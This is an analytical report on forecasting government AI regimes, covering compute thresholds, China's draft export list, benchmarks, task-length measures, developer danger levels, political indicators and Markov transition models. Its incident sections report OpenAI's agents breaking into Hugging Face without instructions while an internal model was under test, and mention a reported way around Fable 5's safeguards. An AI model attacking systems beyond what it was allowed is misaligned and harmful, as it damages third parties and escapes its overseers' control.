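If training efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that first took $C_0$ operations takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

operations after $t$ years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time until it takes only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
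| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

Estimates of the yearly gain differ a lot. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to yearly gains between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. These estimates predate the models of 2026, and gains in predicting text may not carry over to a particular skill such as hacking. Sixfold is above Epoch's range, so it's best treated as a high case.

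Even a threefold yearly gain, the middle of this range, changes how we read current thresholds. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Epoch, the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October 2026. At a threefold gain, the capability that worried American officials in December 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. The largest Chinese models would have used more than that, but still a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. They would have enough compute for that capability at any yearly gain above $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2-fold, provided that Chinese laboratories share fully in the gains and that the American experts were right that the capability took 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

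As hardware gets cheaper, developers train more models above a fixed compute threshold, so the number of models a rule covers can grow every year. Over the same period, the capability that prompted the rule can become available in models below the threshold.

### Three tests in China's draft

One entry in China's draft export list of October 2026 uses three of these metrics. It covers the core technology of a large model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level, which a note defines as the world's top ten. The core technology includes the model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use.

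ChinaTalk and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, both treat these criteria as alternatives, so a model needs to meet only one. If a model had to meet all three, the entry would cover no Chinese model released by late October, because none had reached 10²⁶ operations. If one is enough, at least four of those models qualify on size alone.

News reports don't all agree with this reading. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the restricted models as either ranking in the top ten or both having at least two trillion parameters and being trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A huge model trained without such data would then escape the size test. The law firm and Shivam instead list important data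 as a separate entry. Their reading is more convincing, because the law firm describes that entry's exemptions in detail and explains that they don't excuse a model from the tests of size and ability.

One exemption applies to a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. Outsiders can't check that percentage without the developer's records, so it would make a poor forecast question even if it works as a legal rule.

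The three public tests cover quite different models:

| Model | 10²⁶ operations | Two trillion parameters | World top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below | Above | Depends on the ranking |
| LongCat-2.0 | Below | Below | Depends on the ranking |
| Invented: 500 billion parameters, all active, 40 trillion tokens | Above (1.2 × 10²⁶) | Below | Depends on the ranking |
| Invented: small model that leads one specialised test | Below | Below | Inside |
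| Invented: cheap older model with very heavy use | Below | Below | Inside, by usage |

A parameter count is the number of trained values in a model, and anyone who downloads the weights can check it. Xinhua (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Trivium China (2026) gives 1.6 trillion for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. ChinaTalk argues that the size test matters most for China because its laboratories are short of compute and often build mixture-of-experts models, which are large for the compute that goes into them.

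Size is a weaker indicator of ability than compute, and developers can adjust it to stay below the threshold. A laboratory could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and use the savings for more training data. ChinaTalk also sees a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, since the draft exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3, for example, is well above the size threshold, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so the test would mainly affect its successors and whatever Moonshot has kept private. The number of models above the threshold will probably still grow quickly, because Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

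Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, even though the list is only a draft. They must use these tests to decide for themselves whether their technology is on it, so a vague test affects them before any official refuses a licence.

### What "top ten" means

The ranking test is the vaguest of the three. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but names none of them. It also lists several qualities on which a model could rank, including overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that ranking in the top ten on any one of these might be enough, and that ranking organisations often disagree because they use different tests.

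The Chinese ranking SuperCLUE included only 19 models in November 2026, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), so ten places would cover more than half of them. SuperCLUE also treats models within one point of each other as tied. In HK01's account of the mainland Chinese models, at least ten share the first six places. If a world ranking treated ties the same way, its "top ten" could include far more than ten models.

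The leading Chinese models also change quickly. In June, HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro as the leading Chinese group. By November, the top three Chinese models were Kimi-K3.1-Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. SuperCLUE had by then added very long documents to its tasks and dropped a separate science test, so part of the change in ranking may come from the test rather than the models.

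A legal threshold based on rank, such as the top ten models, doesn't go out of date as efficiency improves. But a model can leave the controlled group just because competitors have overtaken it, without becoming any less dangerous. Rank is also nearly useless for forecasting when AI will alarm a government, because some model always ranks first, however capable the models are.

In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry promised to remove technologies from its list of export bans and restrictions once they are no longer advanced. The ministry also said that it had consulted international practice, and its compute figure matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, the withdrawn American export rule and California's transparency law. This suggests that forecasters guessing the next government's threshold should start with the numbers other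 governments have already used.

### Benchmarks and task length

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. Governments have also begun to use test results in law. China's draft includes accuracy and success rates among its criteria for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. The American order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of hacking ability, so outsiders can't see how close a model is to the threshold.

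Benchmarks stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. SuperCLUE's test on very long documents, which was not among its tasks in June 2026, is already close to that point. In November, HK01 reported, Gemini-4-Argon scored 95.63 on it, against 73.62 for the ranking as a whole. If another model scores 97 next year, a forecaster won't be able to tell whether it is slightly better or far better, because scores can't go much higher. A publisher may also correct faulty questions, which makes scores from before and after the correction not quite comparable.

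A score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and manages its memory. Suppose a model scores 60% with the benchmark publisher's harness and 95% with the model developer's. A question about whether any model will pass 90% could then resolve either way.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

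$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, and "the model can do a day's work" is easier for an official to understand than a percentage on a mathematics test.

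METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has tasks long enough for models to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours".

Suppose, for example, that a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 12 out of 20 sixteen-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 28 hours. If the model completes 13 of the sixteen-hour tasks instead, the horizon jumps to about 49 hours, because the curve now has to extend well beyond the longest task in the set.

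METR's past figures can also change. A correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, enough to reverse the answer to a question about whether a model had passed 10 hours.

### Developers' own danger levels

Several developers publish frameworks in which they define levels of danger and promise stronger safeguards at each. OpenAI, for example, has High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. The company tests a model, compares the results with its written descriptions of the levels and decides which one applies.

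These safety levels are closer to what worries officials than compute or parameter counts are, which makes them attractive as predictors. A company that publicly calls its product dangerous also gives a government a reason to step in. But the company that makes the measurement also pays for the safeguards, and it may hope to please or avoid regulators. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model required it. The change in level therefore reflected the company's caution as well as any rise in danger, so forecasters can't treat it purely as a measure of danger.

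Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's original 2023 version had four levels and included persuasion as a category. The April 2025 revision dropped that category and the two lower levels, so a question about when a model would reach "Medium" for persuasion could no longer be answered. Two companies may also use different tests for levels with similar names, so forecasters shouldn't combine those levels in one data series without a rule for converting one into the other.

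### AIR-10

AIR-10, the tenfold speed-up from the forecasting workshop, measures an AI system's effect on research. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines it to cover only teams that work on better algorithms and new model architectures, excluding those that engineer large training runs or design hardware. The organisers started from a measure used by Anthropic, a twofold speed-up in the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware and efficiency. They raised the threshold to tenfold so that the system would be transformative, and left out the growth of compute because algorithms improve through faster feedback.

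They rejected other definitions of advanced AI because these were too vague to forecast, might describe a system with little effect, or measured only one kind of effect, such as economic growth. AIR-10 has a clear advantage over them because it directly concerns how quickly the next systems will arrive, which affects how long a government has to react.

The proposed test compares ten weeks of work without recent AI to one week with the candidate system. It would be expensive because some of the world's most sought-after researchers would have to give up their usual tools for ten weeks. The result could also depend on how much computing power each team gets, since an experiment that needs five weeks on the available chips can't finish in one week, however capable the AI is. If the test isn't run, a panel of experts would decide. The panel could compare each team's pace before and after it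 got access to the system, but this comparison would lack random assignment.

Company claims about how much work AI does are an unreliable way to estimate how much AI speeds up a team. If AI cuts the time for 80% of a team's work to zero and the rest takes as long as before, the team becomes five times as fast. At 90%, it becomes ten times as fast, so a small error in the share makes a large difference to the estimated speed-up.

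AIR-10 is also a weak predictor of when governments will act. Workshop participants thought that the US government might respond too slowly, partly because passing this threshold would not in itself grab attention. A tenfold speed-up happens inside a company, and officials may hear about it months later. A much less capable system that breaks into a hospital's computers could have more political effect.

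### Choosing a metric that will still be readable

A forecast question should state the threshold as a number, such as 10²⁶ operations, rather than refer to "the threshold for frontier models", because governments can change their thresholds. Asking how many models exceed whatever limit is in force on the resolution date can also be useful, but the answer then partly depends on what legislators do.

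The metric must still be able to measure new models at the forecast's deadline. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months (an assumption for illustration), it grows 64-fold in two years. A model that now manages 16-hour tasks would then manage tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. To resolve a two-year question about the exact time horizon, METR would need tasks at least that long and people to complete them while being timed. A question about whether a model passes 16 hours would avoid this problem, but for the best models it has probably been answered already.

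A forecast question also needs a metric that someone will keep publishing. Compute and parameter counts are safer than most metrics because other people can repeat the calculation if the original publisher stops, although both can be very uncertain when a developer is secretive. A benchmark question should name the version, the harness and the date for reading the score, and state what happens if the publisher later corrects it. A ranking question should name one ranking and explain how to count ties.

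A forecaster can use several metrics together as predictors, because none of them has to settle a dispute. A sensible set would include an input such as compute, a measure of ability such as task length, and a sign that officials can see the danger, such as the danger level a developer assigns to its model. The forecaster should write down beforehand how far a given change in each metric would move the estimate. Otherwise, after a government has acted, the forecaster can too easily pick whichever metric happened to jump the month before.

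A question on Chinese training compute might read: "On 31 December 2028, will Epoch AI's public database give a central estimate of at least 10²⁶ training operations for any model from a developer based in mainland China?" If Epoch has stopped updating the database, three people named in advance would each estimate the compute from active parameters and training tokens, and the median of their estimates would decide the answer.

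## Which political and economic signs to watch

Training compute and task length show how capable AI systems are becoming, but a government's response also depends on politics, money and security. Forecasters therefore need political and economic indicators, which are observable signs whose changes should alter the estimated chance of a transition. Possible indicators appear every week, from committee votes to remarks in interviews, but most don't belong in a forecast.

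A sign is worth watching only if it has a stated mechanism, a date on which outsiders could see it, a lead time and a likelihood ratio. The mechanism explains who would act differently because of the sign, and why. The date is when the sign became public, which can be long after the event. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, first suggested a government shareholding to the Trump administration in early 2025, but according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026), the press reported this only in June 2026. A forecaster who tested the sign using the 2025 date would count more than a year of warning that nobody outside the talks had. The lead time runs from the public date to the transition. A developer can rewrite its launch plans if it has three months' warning, but can do little in three days.

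The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the sign appears before a transition than otherwise:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{transition follows})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no transition follows})}$$

A forecaster can update a forecast by multiplying the odds of a transition by this ratio. In an example with assumed numbers, the chance of a transition in the next six months is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The sign appeared in the six months before 60% of past transitions, but also in 20% of the six-month periods that no transition followed. If the sign appears now, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 9 and the chance rises to 25%. If the forecaster looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the chance falls to about 5%.

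A sign that preceded every past transition does not help forecasters if it also appears in every quiet period. Some member of Congress calls for AI regulation almost every week, so such calls are about as common before a transition as in quiet periods, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio also depends on the transition being forecast, because a sign that makes export licensing more likely may make a domestic licence less likely.

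### Dangerous capabilities and incidents

Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that politicians will reliably give up their attachment to liberty and wide access once the danger from AI becomes visible enough. He thinks developers will go along because they depend on the government's goodwill and on a few large, vulnerable data centres. He calls this outcome inevitable, but that doesn't tell forecasters when to expect it.

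His account of the Fable 5 negotiations is more useful. Anthropic satisfied officials by explaining its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. That safeguard can't work for open weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove it. If officials now expect this kind of protection, the release of an open-weight model with similar abilities is a stronger sign of new restrictions than the release of another closed model.

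After an AI incident, a forecaster should ask whether a licence would have prevented it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing an internal model. Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented the attack, because the model was unreleased. The attack is therefore better evidence for controls on training and internal use than for release licences.

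The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American release licence could not have kept that model's weights off the internet.

Some warnings reach officials before the public hears of them. Amazon's cloud division reportedly told the US government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become informal regulators of the models they host. A private warning from a cloud company may well have a high likelihood ratio, but outsiders learn of it too late to use it in a forecast.

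### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for the best Chinese open models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

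When open models lag only slightly behind closed ones, officials who restrict a dangerous closed model know that an open one will soon match it, which gives them a reason to control the publication of weights. But they may also conclude that licensing closed models only drives customers to Chinese ones. The Cairo Review similarly says that the Fable 5 directive made open Chinese models more attractive to anyone worried that Washington might cut off their access. A forecaster should therefore expect a shrinking lag to make a licence for open weights more likely, but should not assume the same of a licence for API access.

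The lag varies by skill. The House committee reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The committee got this comparison from an American AI developer that competes with Zhipu.

How far open models lag also depends on the hardware a user owns. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. The report estimates a lag of 4.4 months in task length, assuming that users reach open models through a hosting company. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Officials should watch those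 smaller models if they are worried about lone criminals, and the largest ones if they are worried about foreign armies.

The gap between open and closed models will probably close more slowly as it narrows. According to the House committee, some Chinese developers have been copying the outputs of closed models, and copying can't take a model far past its source. Mozilla estimated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, of a doubling each month. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a closed-model doubling, so open models would draw level in about eleven months. They would then overtake the closed models, which is implausible if their developers rely on copying.

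### Military dependence

A government that can't do without a private model has a reason to demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the supplier. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency.

A military's dependence on a private AI developer is a weak sign of coming state control on its own, because a military that gets everything it wants under contract doesn't need to take control. Dependence is a stronger sign when the developer also refuses something the military wants. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved both, yet it didn't lead to state control over training or release.

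Outsiders can see contracts and public quarrels, but they usually learn about classified work from leaks. There is even less evidence about China. The Cairo Review found no sign that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved with the military, but the House committee devoted an annex of its report to Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force.

### State money and shareholdings

The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the number of deals at 43. The largest stake is in Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for its shares and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only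 a few of these deals give the government a say in how the company is run, as its golden share in U.S. Steel does, so news of another shareholding is very weak evidence that state control is coming.

The reported 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, notes that it might need an act of Congress. The stake could even make licensing less likely. Kalash calls such stakes "political insurance", since giving up a little equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation, and a government that owns shares in a company may hesitate to investigate it. When asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump told TIME "I might", which shows interest but no commitment.

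A government can support a company in other ways before taking a stake in it. In India, Sarvam AI received public support, including computing power, and the government was then reported to be considering a small stake in return. Forecasters could therefore watch which companies receive public computing power, as well as which sell shares to the state.

Nvidia may matter more to this forecast than any AI developer, because most frontier developers need its chips. CBS News cites a report that the president was considering a stake in the company. If such a deal gave officials a veto over sales, they could use it to decide who trains large models.

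### Bills, agency staffing and company positions

Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Committee approval is therefore a weak sign that a bill will become law. A scheduled floor vote is a stronger sign, and so is inclusion in the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

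The text of a bill matters as much as its progress, because simply counting "AI safety bills" would treat very different proposals as the same sign. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. These requirements are level 1 on the coding sheet, so the bill could pass without a change of regime. The business group Leadership Now Project wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of the most dangerous models, which would be level 2. The American AI Security Act would require review before release, which is much closer to level 3.

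Drafts can also show what officials are considering. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes this as early contingency planning, which seems right because putting an option in a draft is much easier than adopting it.

Agency staffing shows whether a government could run a licensing system. An agency that must review every frontier model needs skilled testers, secure computers and a budget. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to give all three, along with faster hiring powers, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Budget requests and job advertisements are public and can appear months before new staff start work, but they are ambiguous because voluntary testing needs many of the same people.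 Saving copies is useful because agencies can remove pages. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that more companies had joined its voluntary tests, then soon took it down.

In its blueprint, OpenAI supports compulsory testing of the most capable models before release, but wants CAISI to have no power to approve or block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Companies often support rules of this kind, so another such statement should hardly change a forecast. If a developer asked for an agency that could block its own launches, forecasters should give that much more weight, because the developer would be giving up something valuable. Even then, officials might not want the power. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic backed slower development, the president rejected the idea.

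### Elections and rivalry between states

Elections give a longer and more reliable lead time than most signs because their dates are known in advance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

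The new Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents from January 2027, but it can't enact a licensing law on its own. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The election therefore raises the chance of investigations more than the chance of a federal licensing law. State governments may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more states.

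The House has a new bipartisan AI caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response group after AI failures. It could shorten the time between an incident and a bill.

Rivalry with China tends to tighten export rules and loosen domestic ones. American officials who fear that China will catch up want to deny it chips and models, but they also want American companies to move fast. The president explained his refusal to slow development by saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". After a scandal at Nvidia this autumn, both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the defence bill, while the rules for American developers stayed the same. A forecaster should therefore assign rivalry separate ratios for export licensing and domestic licensing.

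### The Cairo Review's three stages and four triggers

The Cairo Review's staged path for the United States, from visibility through conditional permission to operational integration, brings many of these signs together. Conditional permission gives the government a say over some releases, users and published weights. In operational integration, laboratories work on classified projects in secure facilities and the government directs some of their computing capacity. The essay also names four triggers that could push Washington into this third stage or beyond it, to formal seizure:

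| Stage or trigger | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: visibility | Laws, orders, public testing agreements | Test results, unpublished frameworks |
| Stage 2: conditional permission | Delayed launches, limited releases | Private requests and refusals |
| Stage 3: operational integration | Some contracts, new secure sites | Classified models, allocation of computing |
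| Trigger 1: a model crosses a recognised danger threshold | Company reports, a withheld release | The government's classified tests |
| Trigger 2: officials lose sight of a training run or a jump in ability | Complaints after the event | Almost everything beforehand |
| Trigger 3: the military comes to depend on private models | Public contracts and disputes | Most actual use |
| Trigger 4: a shock from a rival state | A Chinese breakthrough, new sanctions | Intelligence about military use |

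The second trigger is close to useless for outside forecasters, since they can hardly observe something that officials have missed. The first and fourth are the easiest to watch. Even the first stage is partly hidden, though, because the testing framework discussed in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) is unpublished.

The stages didn't occur in order in 2026. In June the government took a second-stage measure by restricting Fable 5, while its main first-stage measure, early access to new models, was still voluntary. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos belongs to the third stage. A forecaster who waited for the first stage to finish before expecting the second would have failed to predict the June directive, so it is safer to treat the stages as three kinds of control that can grow at the same time.

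The triggers also need more exact wording. The essay gives "a major offshore compute loophole" as an example of a geopolitical shock. This had already happened when the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. But officials responded only with chip policy and took no new control of American laboratories.

For China, the essay lists five conditions that could lead to harder measures. A laboratory could become indispensable while resisting the state. A serious safety or political incident could occur. War or an acute crisis could break out, for example over Taiwan. American laboratories could cross a dangerous threshold while Beijing still relied on private companies with other priorities. Beijing could lose control of computing power, for example if its laboratories moved their work to foreign data centres.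 In each case, according to the essay, tighter licensing and more direct instructions would probably come before any seizure.

### Signs that point towards openness

Signs of openness, such as support for American open-weight models, have a likelihood ratio below 1 for a move to licensing. It would be awkward for Congress to promote American open weights while making them hard to publish. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress in early September 2026. According to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the bill would promote qualified American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from hostile states. The House committee, though alarmed about Chinese models, also put "Build the American Alternative" first among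 its groups of recommendations.

The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would lead to more open weights, but if a government agency took over the evaluations and made them compulsory, laboratories would effectively need a licence to publish.

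Objections to licensing are harder to use as evidence. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 8 June 2026, four days before the government restricted Fable 5, argues that state ownership and equity stakes would replace competition with political decisions, and that broad taxes and general rules would be better. Free-market groups make this argument whether or not a licence is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A new objection from a senator with the votes to block a bill would be better evidence.

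The administration has also looked at ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. A government that chooses to "name and shame" users probably has little interest in licensing developers.

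The Republican chairmen of two House committees want to go further and ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Even this ban would leave American developers free to train and release what they like. The sign to watch for is a restriction on open weights from any country, because it would cover American models too.

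### Testing the signs on 2026

Several signs were public before the Fable 5 directive of 12 June 2026, with very different lead times:

| Sign | When it became public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | February | About four months |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release | April | About two months |
| Talks on government shareholdings in AI companies | By 8 June | At least four days |
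| Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5 | After the directive | None |

The Mythos release is the sign with the most convincing mechanism. Anthropic said publicly that a model was too dangerous for ordinary customers, and officials then restricted a public model from the same family. The Cairo Review essay calls Mythos an early version of its first trigger. But the essay appeared after the Fable 5 directive, so the events of June can't count as a successful test of that trigger.

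The attack on Hugging Face looked at least as alarming as Mythos. AI agents had broken into a real company without instructions to do so, and investigators only later traced them to OpenAI. Yet the main agreement that followed, in September, was voluntary and gave no official the power to stop a release. Someone who had learned from Mythos that visible danger leads to restrictions would have expected stronger ones.

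Several things could explain the difference, and one case on each side is too few to choose between them. The July attack involved an internal model, which a release restriction wouldn't have covered. Officials may have felt less need for new powers because developers were already consulting them after June. They may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic, or not wanted to restrict American companies shortly before an election.

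The score also depends on how the forecaster counts transitions. On the loose count, Mythos preceded a transition and the attack didn't, giving one hit and one false alarm. On the strict count, the June restrictions were too short to qualify, so both signs were false alarms. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, ten days after it cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. If developers still needed clearance on 9 September, Mythos would become a hit on the strict count too.

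Two cases can't validate an indicator under either count, because a likelihood ratio needs four numbers: how often the sign appeared before a transition, how often it failed to appear before one, how often it appeared without a transition following, and how often neither happened. A forecaster who looks only at Mythos and Hugging Face has chosen two periods in which a sign appeared and has no evidence about periods in which it didn't. The other American transition on the loose count is the export rule of January 2025. If no company had withheld a dangerous model before that rule, the case counts as a miss for the Mythos sign.

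Even after adding quiet periods to the data, a sign's value remains very uncertain when only one transition is on record. Suppose the sign appeared before that transition and in one of ten quarters without one (invented numbers). The estimated ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, which would be an excellent indicator. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100% for the share of transitions preceded by the sign, and from about 0.25% to 45% for the share of quiet quarters with it. Combining the extremes gives a ratio between about 0.06 and about 400, so the sign could be strong evidence for or against a transition.

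For now, a forecaster has to set these likelihood ratios by judgement and should keep them modest. A ratio of 2 raises a 10% chance to about 18%, which is a reasonable response to another release like Mythos. The forecaster should also record each occurrence of a sign on the day it becomes public, including the many that are not followed by a change.

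## How to model moves between regimes

A likelihood ratio adjusts the chance of one transition at a time, but a country can move more than once. The United States could license frontier models in 2027, end licensing in 2029 and take control of the laboratories in 2030, so a forecast for 2031 has to add up the probabilities of many possible routes. A model with one state for each regime can do this.

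There appears to be no published model of this kind for AI regimes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the circumstances in which the US would leave light-touch regulation for a national project as an open research question, and gives no rates. The closest AI models track changes in strategy rather than regime. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators, developers, users and commentators tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs, and the model calculates how often the system moves from one combination of strategies to another. *Both eyes open* (2023) applies similar methods to regulators and AI companies. The transition probabilities in these models come from assumed payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how often real governments change course.

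Forecasters therefore have to borrow methods from political science, which models moves between democracy and dictatorship, and from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or stay out of hospital.

### A table of yearly chances

The simplest version uses yearly observations of the regime. The rows of the matrix below represent the starting regimes, in the order open, licensed, state-controlled. Each row gives the chance of being in each regime a year later. All the numbers are invented.

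$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.10 & 0.02 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.02 & 0.10 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix}$$

An open country has a 10% chance of moving to licensing next year and a 2% chance of moving to state control, which leaves an 88% chance of staying open. Each row of the transition matrix has to add up to 100%.

To get from one year to the next, the forecaster multiplies the current probabilities by the matrix:

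$$x(t+1) = x(t)P$$

A country that starts open has a 2% chance of being state-controlled after one year. After two years there are three ways to be there. It could stay open and then move (0.88 × 0.02), become licensed and then move (0.10 × 0.05), or move at once and stay (0.02 × 0.88). These add up to 4.0%. Repeating the multiplication gives the middle columns of this table:

| Year | Open | Licensed | State-controlled | State-controlled at some point so far |
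|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 78% | 18% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 57% | 34% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 45% | 16.6% | 25.5% |

If the matrix never changed, the probabilities would eventually settle at 25% open, 50% licensed and 25% state-controlled. Countries would still move between regimes, but the moves in each direction would cancel out. This long-run distribution is a poor forecast for the next few years. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) fitted a matrix with 21 states to the political regimes of 195 countries from 1800 to 2018. In that model, the share of autocracies rises to 34% in 2063 before falling to its long-run value of 28%.

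### Being there and having been there

In the last two columns of the table, the country has a 9.7% chance of being state-controlled at the end of year five and a 12.0% chance of having been state-controlled at some point by then. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is the chance that the country enters state control but has left it by the end of year five.

To calculate the 12%, the forecaster changes the bottom row of the matrix to 0, 0, 1, so that a country never leaves state control once it enters. The probability of state control in year five is then the probability that the country has entered it by that year. The gap between this figure and the one from the original matrix widens with time, because more countries have had a chance to leave, and is almost nine percentage points by year ten.

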